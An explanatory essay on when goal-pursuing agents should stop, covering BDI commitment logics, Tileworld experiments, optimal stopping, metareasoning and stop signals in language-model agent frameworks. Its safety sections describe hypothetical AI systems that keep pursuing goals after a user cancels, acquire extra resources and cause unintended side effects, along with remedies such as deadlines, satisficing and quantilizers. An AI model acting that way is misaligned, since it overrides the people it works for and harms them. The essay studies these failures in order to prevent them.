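Disengagement can be partial. A student who loses hope during an exam may give up mentally but stay in the room and daydream. People can also replace a goal with a more modest one. The customer with the old copper line might accept a cheaper contract for 35 Mbit/s. The repair would then have failed, but the agent could complete the smaller task.

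This exit condition only requires the carpenter to expect that the nail won't go in, not to establish that it never will. People with little confidence will therefore drop some tasks they could have finished. In laboratory tasks, people often make the opposite error, staying with a goal after a better option has appeared, and they usually score worse for it. Psychologists have tended to model this as a bias, though some now argue that persistence saves mental effort and keeps a person going when the rewards of a long project are still far off.

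### Persistent goals

Designers of belief-desire-intention agents wanted a more exact rule. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states, respectively. A belief can be as simple as a stored speed reading that the program acts on.

The standard definition dates from 1990, when Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central concept is the persistent goal. In slightly simplified notation, an agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* when:

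P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) )

The first part is the belief that *p* is currently false. The second is the goal that *p* should become true later. The third is that before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that *p* is now true or that *p* will never be true (□¬*p*). If *p* is "the connection reaches 50 Mbit/s", the agent may stop only when it believes the connection has reached that speed or never will, and not because of boredom, cost or a more urgent ticket.

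TOTE's basic unit has only the first of these exits. The second lets an agent leave an impossible task, but only if it recognises that the task is impossible.

The rule is still too rigid for an agent that works for somebody else. If the customer moves house, the repair is neither finished nor impossible, so the persistent goal stays in force. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version tied to a reason, *q*. The agent may also drop the goal when it believes that *q* is false:

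BEFORE( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) )

If *q* is "the customer wants this repair", the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes she has cancelled. The designer has to choose the right reason for *q*, because if *q* were "the ticket is open" and nobody closed the ticket, the agent would go on repairing a line that no one wanted. Researchers call a commitment without *q* fanatical and one with *q* relativised.

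### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) objected to defining intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. They made intention a separate attitude so they could define agents with the same beliefs and goals but different degrees of commitment.

Their logic represents the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent can choose between actions. Something is inevitable if it holds on every branch and optional if it holds on at least one. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent regards as possible. Suppose the agent intends that φ will inevitably come about, where φ is "the speed is at least 50 Mbit/s". The three strategies differ in how long the agent must keep this intention. In the table, ◇φ means that φ holds eventually.

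| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | The line proves to be dead | The customer cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | It keeps trying | It keeps trying |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It drops the repair | It keeps trying |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It drops the repair | It drops the repair, if the message changes its goals |

In the dead-line case, a digger has cut the cable and the provider has decided not to replace it. The blind agent switches channels and restarts the modem indefinitely, because it would stop only if it believed it had succeeded. The single-minded agent stops when it no longer believes that any sequence of events leads to 50 Mbit/s. The open-minded agent stops too. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, so when it loses that belief it also loses the goal, and may then drop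 the intention.

If the customer cancels while the cable is intact, the repair is still possible, so a single-minded agent carries on. This kind of overrun annoys customers. An open-minded agent can stop, but its strategy doesn't connect the customer's message to its goals, so another part of the program has to read the message and remove the goal.

Under Rao and Georgeff's definition, a goal is possible if this agent or any other agent can bring it about. If a field engineer can splice the cable next week, the repair is still possible, so a single-minded support agent keeps its intention even after handing the work over. This is useful if the agent should check on the engineer later, but a nuisance if it tests the dead line every minute until then.

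The strategies set the earliest moment at which the agent may stop, but not the latest. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom against infinite deferral, under which an agent eventually gives up every intention. They note that this also covers maintenance goals and suggest restricting the axiom to actions if a designer doesn't want that. The axiom sets no deadline, so an agent that believes it has restored the connection could keep the intention for another year and still satisfy every axiom.

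Under this axiom, a blindly committed agent must eventually drop its intention, but it can't do so before it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff prove that such an agent will inevitably come to believe this. If nobody can repair the line, that belief will be false. They also prove that if the agent is "competent", meaning its beliefs are always true, it will achieve what it intends. A competent agent therefore can't be blindly committed to repairing a line that nobody can repair, because the axioms would imply that it succeeds. Rao and Georgeff accept that real agents can rarely be competent, since competence requires true beliefs about the future.

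An agent can also drop an intention too early because it predicts success. In the "Little Nell" problem, named after a heroine in danger of being run over by a train, an agent intends to rescue her, predicts that the rescue will make her safe, and then drops the intention as unnecessary. A support agent would make this mistake if it planned a software update, predicted a speed of 53 Mbit/s and closed the ticket before installing anything. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the agent avoids the error because it can also reason that it may fail if it doesn't carry out its intended actions.

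The exit test depends on whether the intention concerns a means or an end. If φ is "I have run the update", the agent may stop once it believes it has run the update. If φ is "the speed is at least 50", it needs to know the speed. Their logic requires an agent to notice that it has performed an action but not to know whether the action succeeded. Designers can also mix the strategies. For example, an agent can be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it stays ready to drop the repair but does not reconsider an update once it has chosen one.

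In all three strategies, dropping an intention changes only the agent's state of mind. It does not undo a half-installed update, so Harland and colleagues specify a separate procedure for aborting a goal.

### How often to reconsider

Checking whether a goal is still achievable and still wanted takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the agent's assumptions. An agent that reconsiders after every step may therefore get less done than one that just carries out its plan, though an agent that never reconsiders can spend a long time on a plan that no longer makes sense.

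Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and a changing environment in which researchers could measure this trade-off. The agent moves across a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher chooses. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment.

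In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They tested both in several types of environment and found that commitment can help, even though a committed agent sometimes continues with a plan after a better one becomes available.

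Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the work in a more complex version where the agent also had to refuel and could earn more for tiles of the right shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before completing it, while the least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed.

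More committed agents generally scored higher. The benefit was small in slow worlds, grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. The gap between the most and least committed agents was statistically clearest at a rate of change of 20, on a scale from 1 to 60. It was not significant at either end, because luck made the scores vary too much in the slowest world and both agents failed at nearly everything in the fastest.

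Pollack explains the peak by two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. An agent has more new options to consider and less time to think, so it gains more by ignoring new options. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more with each good opportunity it ignores. Her committed agents were partly protected from this loss because an option that looked important enough could override the commitment.

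Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, also varied the time that planning took. In their 2001 version, an agent scored by reaching holes on a grid, and making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Each trial lasted 15,000 steps, and they ran 25 trials per setting. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

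When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, and the cautious one overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. As planning took longer, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, since it made a new plan after every step. Planning time probably explains part of the difference from Pollack's results, in which strong commitment never did worse on average, because her agents' reasoning took time at every rate of change. But the two scales of change are not directly comparable, and the override makes her committed agent less rigid than a bold one.

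Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides while it runs whether to reconsider. Its control loop updates its beliefs at every step and then compares the value of the next planned action with the estimated value of deliberating. Ideally, the agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions. In the Tileworld they used a rough estimate. The agent reconsiders when

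distance to the chosen hole > average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and about two holes have appeared since the last deliberation. The threshold is then 5. An agent 7 squares from its hole reconsiders, since a closer one may well have appeared, and an agent 4 squares away keeps going.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both fixed strategies at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it was about as effective as the bold agent but moved much less. However, Schut and Wooldridge told it how often holes appeared and disappeared, which agents often don't know, and those rates stayed the same throughout a run.

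The agent's commitment fell as planning took longer, which is surprising if commitment is supposed to save planning time. They explain that more holes appear while the agent is making a slow plan, so the plan goes out of date sooner. The Tileworld rule above also contributes, because it omits their general model's penalty for time spent deliberating. Slower planning therefore cannot discourage the agent from reconsidering.

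These experiments concern how often an agent consults its beliefs, which the commitment strategies take for granted. A bold agent updates its beliefs at every step but still walks to a hole that has vanished, because it doesn't compare those beliefs with its plan until the plan is over. A support agent could fail similarly if it received the customer's cancellation during a long sequence of modem changes and didn't act on it until the end. That would be bad behaviour at any realistic rate of change. Cancellation is better handled as an override, like the important options in Pollack's design, while routine speed readings can wait for the next scheduled check.

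### How much evidence is enough

The rules for dropping a goal depend on what the agent believes. In these logics an agent either holds a belief or doesn't, although real evidence comes in degrees. The support agent sees low readings, failed updates and sometimes a clean test, and some procedure has to convert these into a belief that the goal is "achieved" or "impossible" before either rule can apply.

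Take an invented case in which 10% of the lines behind such complaints are dead. On a sound line, each round of changes restores the speed with a probability of 30%. After *n* failed rounds, the probability that the line is dead is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ)

That is about 40% after five failures, 80% after ten and 99% after twenty. It never reaches 100%, so an agent that had to be certain before giving up would try forever, as the basic TOTE unit does. An agent that gives up at 95% stops after 15 rounds, and one that gives up at 99% stops after 20. The persistent-goal rule is consistent with both thresholds and provides no basis for choosing between them.

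The two formal theories also treat doubt differently, which is easy to miss because Rao and Georgeff equate the fanatically committed agent with a competent single-minded one. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, the agent may give up when it believes the goal is impossible, which requires the line to be dead in every world it considers possible. Under the single-minded rule, it may give up when it no longer believes the goal is possible, which requires the line to be dead in only one of those worlds. An agent that seriously considers both a dead line and a sound one must therefore continue under the first rule but may stop at once under the second. Taken literally, the single-minded rule would have kept the agent from accepting the repair, because there was a 10% chance from the start that the line was dead. A designer who uses that logic still has to set a threshold below which possibilities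 are too unlikely to count.

A defender of these theories can answer that estimating the state of a line is a separate problem. One component estimates probabilities and produces beliefs, another applies the commitment rule, and engineers can improve either without changing the other. Rao and Georgeff themselves did not think their categories were enough to describe realistic agents. They mainly wanted to show that their logic could define different types of agent.

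The separation works as long as one level of confidence suits every use of a belief. For the support agent it doesn't, because a wrong decision would harm a customer with a medical alarm more than most others. If the agent has only the belief that the line is dead, it must treat all customers alike. To treat them differently, it needs the probability that the line is dead and some measure of the harm, so a rule that uses only beliefs isn't enough.

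An agent can learn that a goal is impossible sooner from a direct test than from repeated failures. Suppose the agent can run a line test that finds no signal on 95% of dead lines and, by mistake, on 2% of sound ones. One such result, before any repair attempt, raises the probability of a dead line from 10% to 84%. The agent would need about eleven failed rounds of repairs to learn as much, and each round would interrupt the customer's connection. A loop that tests only for success has to rely on these failed rounds for evidence that the goal is impossible.

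### Whether the goal should be active

Even an agent with perfect evidence would have to decide whether it should be pursuing this goal now. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that feedback regulates the pursuit of a target without explaining why the target is active, and it extends this argument to intentions. An agent can hold an intention for months while it stays dormant, becomes active, or gives way to something else. Commitment explains why the agent still has the intention, but not when the agent should act on it. The paper calls this the activation problem.

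Its main example is a personal assistant that receives three signals in quick succession: a critical warning from a work system, a burst of messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning would normally come first. If the messages are instead about a child on the way to hospital, the warning can wait or go to a colleague. The assistant has all the information in both cases, and the hard part is judging what matters most at that moment.

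Perceptual control theory has part of an answer, since a higher loop sets the target of a lower one. For the assistant, a loop for the family's welfare might override the one for work. But something still has to set the priorities at the top of the hierarchy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that agents working on someone's behalf have a mandate, an authorisation that the person can revoke. When the customer cancels her repair, she withdraws the agent's authority to continue, whatever the agent believes about the line. A single-minded agent would have no right to carry on, even though the repair is still possible. Cohen and Levesque's reason *q* can express this if the designer makes *q* the mandate.

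The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that agents designed this way stop at better times. But it identifies a case that the rules for persistent goals don't cover. During an outage, the provider may want its agent to set aside one customer's slow connection, help restore service to the district, and then return to her. Her repair is neither finished nor impossible, and she still wants it. The agent therefore needs a way to suspend the goal without dropping it, and a condition for resuming it.

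## When continuing is worth its cost

The rules for dropping a goal don't specify how sure an agent must be that a task is hopeless before it gives up. In optimal stopping theory, the agent instead compares the value of stopping now with the expected value of continuing, minus the costs, at each step. It stops when continuing is worth no more than stopping. To make this comparison, it needs probabilities and a value for each outcome, but not a firm belief that the goal is achieved or impossible.

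### Comparing two values

*Optimal Stopping and Applications*, an online textbook by the mathematician Thomas Ferguson, defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations with known probabilities and a reward for stopping after each one. The theory grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on statistical tests that examine data as they arrive. In Ferguson's first example, someone selling a house receives offers daily and has to judge whether the chance of a better one is worth the money that each day of waiting costs.

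A recursive equation gives the best choice at every point:

V(*s*) = max{ R(*s*), −*c* + E[V(*s*′)] }

Here *s* is everything the agent knows so far, including its attempts and their results. R(*s*) is the value of stopping now, and *c* is the cost of one more step. *s*′ is what the agent will know after that step, and E is the average over the possible results, weighted by probability. V(*s*) is the value of being in *s* if the agent makes the best choices from then on. V appears on both sides because an agent that continues can still stop at any later step.

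If the agent has to stop by some last step, it can solve the equation backwards from there. This method, called backward induction, quickly becomes impractical. If each observation can take ten values, 20 observations produce 10²⁰ possible histories, which Ferguson considers too many for a computer to work through.

### Giving up after the fourth failure

Smaller problems fit in a table. Suppose a task is solvable with probability 0.8. If it is solvable, each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and if it isn't, every attempt fails. Success is worth 100, an attempt costs 12, and giving up is worth 0. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

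*q*ₙ = 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected gain from one more attempt | V, with the best choices from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 28.0 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −2.0 | 0 (stop) |

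An attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 12 ÷ 100, or 0.12. The chance is 0.17 after three failures but falls to 0.10 after four, so the agent should stop after the fourth failure. The last column, V, is calculated backwards from that stopping point. After two failures, for example, V is −12 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 4.7, or 16.5, where 4.7 is V after three failures.

When the agent gives up after four failures, there is still a one in five chance that the task is solvable. Over many such tasks, 5% will be solvable tasks that it abandoned. More attempts would reduce that share but also lower the average result. With a limit of ten attempts per task, the average would fall from 47.4 to 36.7, and with a limit of 26 the agent would lose money overall. The 48 it has already spent on the four failures should not affect the decision, because stopping won't recover it.

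This calculation supplies the threshold that the persistent-goal rule lacked. If success were worth 1,000, perhaps because the customer relies on the connection for a medical alarm, an attempt would be worth making as long as its chance of success was at least 0.012, and the agent should give up after the eighth failure. A tenfold increase in value justifies only four more attempts because, by then, each failure roughly halves the chance of success.

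The answer is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. If half the tasks were solvable instead of 80%, the agent should give up after two failures. Optimal stopping theory assumes the decision-maker knows these numbers, but an agent facing a new kind of task usually doesn't.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

The agent in the table can find its stopping point without the last column by comparing stopping now with making one more attempt and then stopping. Ferguson calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the textbook, he proves that the rule is optimal for a class of problems that Chow and Robbins named the monotone case. A problem is monotone if, once the rule calls for stopping, it does so at every later step, whatever the agent observes.

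The example is monotone because each failure lowers the chance of success while the cost of an attempt stays at 12. The proof works backwards from the last attempt. Suppose the agent is allowed ten attempts and has failed nine times. The tenth would lose money on average, so the agent should stop. After eight failures, the ninth would also lose money on average, and the tenth couldn't make up for it, so the agent should stop there too. The same reasoning rules out every attempt back to the fifth. Without a limit on attempts, the proof needs a further condition, which holds here because the reward can't exceed 100 while the total cost keeps growing.

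Ferguson applies the rule to proofreading. Each reading of a manuscript has a fixed cost, and so does each misprint left in it. The reader should stop when the number of misprints the next reading is expected to find is no more than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a misprint. Suppose a reading costs twice as much as a leftover misprint, the manuscript has 20 misprints on average, and each reading catches half of those that remain. The first four readings would find 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 misprints on average, so the reader should stop after the third. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the number left doesn't depend on the number already found, so the reader can fix the number of readings in advance. Ferguson notes that testing software for bugs is the same problem.

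In another of his examples, continuing risks what one already has. A burglar gains something from each successful burglary but loses everything if caught. If each burglary succeeds with probability 0.9 and brings in 1,000 on average when it does, he should retire once he has 9,000, because the expected gain and expected loss from one more burglary are then both 900. A support agent faces a similar risk if each further change to a modem might undo the repair.

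Looking one step ahead fails when a step is worthwhile only because of the steps that follow it. In Ferguson's smallest case, the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 after one step and 2 after two. An agent using the look-ahead rule compares 1 with 0 and stops, so it misses the reward of 2.

An agent can easily meet this problem in practice. Suppose the agent in the table has failed four times and can now run a diagnostic test that shows for certain whether the task is solvable, at a cost of 5. Running the test and then stopping would lose 5, so the one-step rule rejects it. But there is a 0.2 probability that the test will show the task is solvable. The agent can then keep trying until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average, and expect to earn 100 − 24 = 76. The test is therefore worth 0.2 × 76 − 5 = 10.2, and the agent should continue. Running the test before the first attempt would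 have been better still, raising the expected result of the whole task from 47.4 to 55.8.

The lecture notes *Optimal stopping* split the benefit of continuing into the gain from one more step and the expected benefit of the steps after it. The later benefit counts only where it is positive, since otherwise the agent can stop. The one-step rule ignores the later benefit, so it can underestimate the value of continuing but never overestimate it. Ferguson points out that continuing is therefore optimal whenever the rule favours it. An agent that uses the rule with correct probabilities and costs may stop too early but never too late. To improve the rule with little extra computation, he suggests looking one step ahead until that favours stopping, and only then looking two steps ahead.

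### When to stop thinking

The diagnostic test doesn't repair anything. Its whole value lies in what the agent does differently afterwards, and the same is true of thinking. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this reasoning to deliberation in their book *Do the Right Thing*. The value of a computation *k* is

VOC(*k*) = E[value of the best action after *k*] − value of the action that looks best now − cost of *k*

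An agent should stop deliberating when no available computation has an expected benefit greater than its cost. In *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of a book chapter, Yaxin Liu writes that a computation isn't worthwhile if the time it takes outweighs the gain or if it can't make a difference.

Suppose the support agent values switching the channel at 40. It values a software update at either 60 or 10, with equal probability, so at 35 on average. Reading the modem's error log would show which value is right, but the delay would reduce the value of the outcome by 4. Without the log, the agent switches the channel and gets 40. With it, the agent gets 60 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 50 before subtracting the delay. Reading the log is therefore worth 50 − 40 − 4 = 6. If the update were worth either 38 or 32, the agent would switch the channel whatever the log showed,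 so reading it would only lose 4 to the delay.

Calculating the exact value of running a computation can take longer than running it, so agents need an approximation. A common one assumes that the agent will act after one more computation. This is a form of one-step look-ahead and has the same weakness. Two facts can together reverse a decision that neither would change alone, and an agent that values them one at a time will look up neither. The approximation works well when each further computation helps less than the one before. But planning programs often run for a while with no improvement and then find a much better plan, which an agent will miss if it stops as soon as improvement stalls.

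### Ending one activity to start another

Stopping an activity usually frees the agent to do something else, so the value of stopping depends on the alternatives. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, built this into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. They call a course of action that lasts for several steps an option, and define it by three parts, ⟨*I*, π, β⟩. *I* is the set of states in which the option can start. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The termination condition

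β: *S*⁺ → [0, 1]

gives the probability that the option ends on arriving in a given state. *S*⁺ is the set of all states, including the terminal state that ends the whole task. The option continues for certain where β is 0 and ends for certain where β is 1. For an option that opens a door, β recognises that the door is open.

Most stage models have no exit condition, but every option has one, and it doesn't have to test for success. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that docks with a battery charger. They suggest setting β, the probability of terminating, to 1 when the robot has docked and wherever the charger is out of sight, so that the same function covers both completion and one kind of giving up.

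If the termination condition β depends only on the current state, an option can't stop after a set time or number of failures unless the state includes that information. Sutton and colleagues therefore allow termination to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. This makes timeouts possible, as well as rules such as "stop after success or four failures."

The designer can still choose a poor β, but Sutton and colleagues prove that the agent can improve on it while running. Q(*s*, *o*) is the value of continuing option *o* from state *s* until it ends by itself, and V(*s*) is the value of choosing again in *s*. If the agent ends the option whenever Q(*s*, *o*) < V(*s*), it does at least as well on average as it would by following β alone, and it does better if it has any chance of reaching such a state.

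In one test, an agent had to cross a two-dimensional space using controllers that each led straight to one of seven landmarks. When it had to follow each controller all the way to its landmark, the best route took 600 steps. When it could switch controllers early, the route took 474. The best possible route, ignoring the landmarks, took 425. The agent only needed each controller to bring it closer to its destination, so requiring it to reach each landmark exactly was an unnecessarily strict exit condition.

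The guarantee assumes that the agent's value estimates are correct and that the model includes any loss caused by switching. For example, a support agent that abandons a software update halfway may leave the modem unusable. If the value of choosing again doesn't include this loss, the agent will switch too readily.

### An agent with no reason to stop

In Disney's film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full. In his Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017), then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a capable AI system could behave the same way. In his version, the broom runs a program that chooses actions with a high expected score, and the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. Even though extra water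 adds nothing to the score, a program that puts the probability of a full cauldron at 99.9% and has resources to spare will use them to raise that probability, for instance in case the cauldron has a leak.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on the book, an agent that only wants to make ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing.

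The argument has four premises.

1. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected score.
2. The score is 1 if the goal holds and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is therefore the probability of the goal, and effort costs nothing.
3. The agent is never completely certain that the goal holds.
4. The agent always has some action available that would raise the probability of the goal at least slightly.

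In the recursive equation, *c* is zero and the value of continuing is always a little above R(*s*), so continuing always scores higher than stopping.

The fourth premise holds only if the agent can correct the errors it finds, say by making a tenth paperclip when it counts nine. Counting alone doesn't raise the probability of the goal, because it doesn't change how many paperclips there are. A count may raise or lower the agent's confidence, but averaged over the possible results, that confidence stays the same. By Russell and Wefald's rule, a count that couldn't change what the agent does would be worthless. Bostrom's agent has a reason to keep checking because it can correct its errors, but an agent whose work is irreversible, such as one that has already sent a letter and can't send another, doesn't have that reason.

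Suppose the probability of an error is 0.01, and each check finds nine tenths of the remaining errors, which the agent then corrects. Averaged over what the checks might find, the error probability falls to 0.001 after the first check, 0.0001 after the second, and so on. The first check lowers it by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and each later check by a tenth as much as the one before. If checks use no time or other resources, every one is worth making and the agent never stops, even though all the checks after the first lower the error probability by a total of only 0.001.

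Suppose we deduct 0.001 on the same scale for each check. The first check gains 0.009, or 0.008 after the deduction, so the agent makes it. The second would gain only 0.0009, a net loss of 0.0001, so the agent stops after one check. Its expected result is 0.998, compared with 0.99 for no checks. Each later check would gain even less, so the problem is monotone and looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop.

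A support agent that never stopped but could only repeat speed tests would only waste time and slow the customer's connection. Soares's more alarming conclusion also requires the agent to be able to obtain more resources and use them in ways nobody intended. Some agents don't satisfy the first premise either. ReAct agents end a run by generating a finishing action and don't calculate an expected score. But if developers reward a model for success and never penalise extra steps, training might push it towards behaving as if it calculated one.

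### Charging for effort

People usually stop recounting paperclips because they have other things to do. While a support agent retests a repaired line, another customer has to wait, and a designer can lower the agent's score for that waiting time.

Even a tiny cost per check eventually makes the agent stop checking. If each check costs 0.0001, the agent makes two, and at a trillionth it makes ten. In general, dividing the cost by ten adds only one check. This assumes that each check removes most of the remaining error. If all the checks used the same faulty meter, repeating them would soon gain nothing, and the agent would do better to look for another kind of check. That might be a reading from a different instrument, or a check whose cost nobody has thought to estimate.

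An agent stops at the right time only if its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, includes the costs that matter. Suppose each speed test interrupts a video call, which costs the customer 0.02, but the agent counts only the 0.001 for computing. It will run a test that gains 0.009, even though the test costs 0.021 in total. The agent then stops at the best time according to its own utility function, but it should have stopped before running that test.

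Such omissions are more dangerous in more capable agents, which are better at finding plans that exploit whatever the score leaves out. Soares quotes Russell's warning that a system which optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Penalising the system for its trades or computing time would limit how long it traded but give it no reason to avoid the crash. A designer could try to penalise side effects in general, but Soares lists this as an open research problem.

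### Setting a deadline

A deadline removes later opportunities to improve the score. If the goal is "the cauldron is full at noon", nothing the broom does after noon can change the score, so a pure maximiser would be indifferent between continuing and stopping. The designer has to add a rule that favours stopping, or a very small penalty for continuing.

A deadline limits how long an overrun can last but not how much effort the agent puts in before then, because the agent still has as much reason to overdo things. If checks take a minute each and carry no penalty, an agent with an hour left will make 60 of them, even if the first removes nine tenths of the risk. A powerful agent could also do a lot of damage in an hour.

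The wording of a goal also affects whether an agent stops. "As soon as possible" sounds more urgent than "by noon" but sets no deadline, so an agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible may fetch it quickly and then keep checking indefinitely that it did. Even with a fixed deadline, an agent that isn't sure its clock is right will see some small chance that the deadline hasn't passed, so it still has a reason to keep checking, though a weaker one.

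### Stopping when the agent is sure enough

The designer can instead leave the score unchanged and tell the agent to stop once the probability of success reaches a chosen threshold. In the checking example, the agent stops before its first check if the threshold is 99%, and after two checks if it is 99.95%. The first premise then no longer holds, because the agent declines actions that would raise its expected score.

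A confidence threshold has to end the agent's loop rather than give it a new goal to maximise. If the agent is told to make sure that its confidence is at least 99.95%, and it maximises the probability of having done that, it can treat its own confidence estimate as uncertain and start checking it.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the cost of removing the remaining doubt. With a threshold of 99%, the agent skips a check that has a net value of 0.008. With a threshold of 99.95%, it makes a second check that has a net loss of 0.0001 if checks cost 0.001. The agent may also be unable to reach the threshold. On the customer's old copper line, no number of attempts will make it 99% sure that it has delivered 50 Mbit/s. It needs a separate rule for giving up, which can be based on the value of continuing.

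### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing broom would consider plans one at a time and carry out the first one that had, say, a 99% chance of filling the cauldron.

The threshold for "good enough" can depend on the cost of continuing. In Ferguson's house-selling problem, a seller who wants to maximise does best by accepting the first offer at or above a fixed level, so from the outside they look like a satisficer. At that level, the expected improvement from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 and each costs 2 to wait for, the seller should accept the first offer of 80 or more. If waiting costs 8, the level falls to 60.

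Satisficing poses a safety problem because it sets a minimum and no maximum. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 99%, so that plan passes the test too. The broom carries out the first passing plan it considers, so satisficing relies on the search to find an ordinary plan first. That may be reasonable for an agent that imitates people, but any safety then comes from the search rather than the threshold.

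Capping the score would not help, since the broom's score already never goes above 1. As Soares points out, the open-endedness comes from maximising the expected score. Making the agent risk-averse would not help here either, because with only two possible scores, any agent that prefers a full cauldron to an empty one will still act to raise the probability of a full one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits how hard an agent optimises. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted pattern of behaviour, such as what people usually do. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

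With *q* at 0.1, no action can be more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what the trusted behaviour would cause, even if the score omits that harm. None of the other remedies gives a guarantee about harm that the score omits.

Suppose that after a repair, 60% of technicians run one speed test, 30% run two, 9% run three and 1% run more. If the agent's score doesn't penalize tests, more tests always rank higher. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks from the top tenth of this distribution, so it runs three tests nine times out of ten and more than three otherwise. It tests more than most technicians do, but it still stops because it only picks numbers of tests that technicians run.

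This works only if the quantilizer chooses the whole plan at once. Suppose it instead decides after each test whether to run another. Of the technicians who have run three tests, one in ten runs a fourth. Continuing ranks higher than stopping and makes up the whole top tenth, so the quantilizer always continues. Only 1% of all technicians run a fourth test. A quantilizer that chooses whole plans runs it 10% of the time, while one that chooses step by step runs it every time. The factor of ten applies again at each of the many decisions in a long run. Agent loops choose one action at a time, so this is a serious problem for the design.

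The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the technicians often retest lines while customers are on video calls, the quantilizer may do so up to ten times as often. If the task is new, there may be no trusted behaviour to start from. In a reply to a reader's comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, the writer calls the idea cool but considers it an open problem how to train a quantilizer in practice.

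## What ends the loop in language-model agents

After each model turn, the runtime reads a signal and either calls the model again or stops. In most agent software, the model itself produces this signal, so developers add other stopping conditions in case the signal never comes.

### The stop signal

Wang and colleagues examined what ends the loop in seventeen widely used agent frameworks, using documentation and source code they read in August and September 2026. In thirteen, the runtime acts on something the model generated. In three (LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify and Semantic Kernel), the framework's own code determines when to stop. They left the last, CrewAI, unclassified because its documentation gives an iteration cap but no rule for normal completion. They chose the frameworks for variety rather than by sampling, and defaults change, so the counts describe only these frameworks at that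 time.

| Signal | Example | What stops the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A turn without tool calls | OpenAI Agents SDK | The model returns text of the required type and requests no tool |
| A finishing tool | smolagents, from Hugging Face | The model calls `final_answer` |
| A marker in the text | CAMEL | A message contains the string `CAMEL_TASK_DONE` |
| A rule owned by the runtime | LlamaIndex Workflows | A step in the workflow returns a `StopEvent` |
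| A mixture | LangGraph | The developer's own routing rules, or a turn without tool calls in the ready-made agent |

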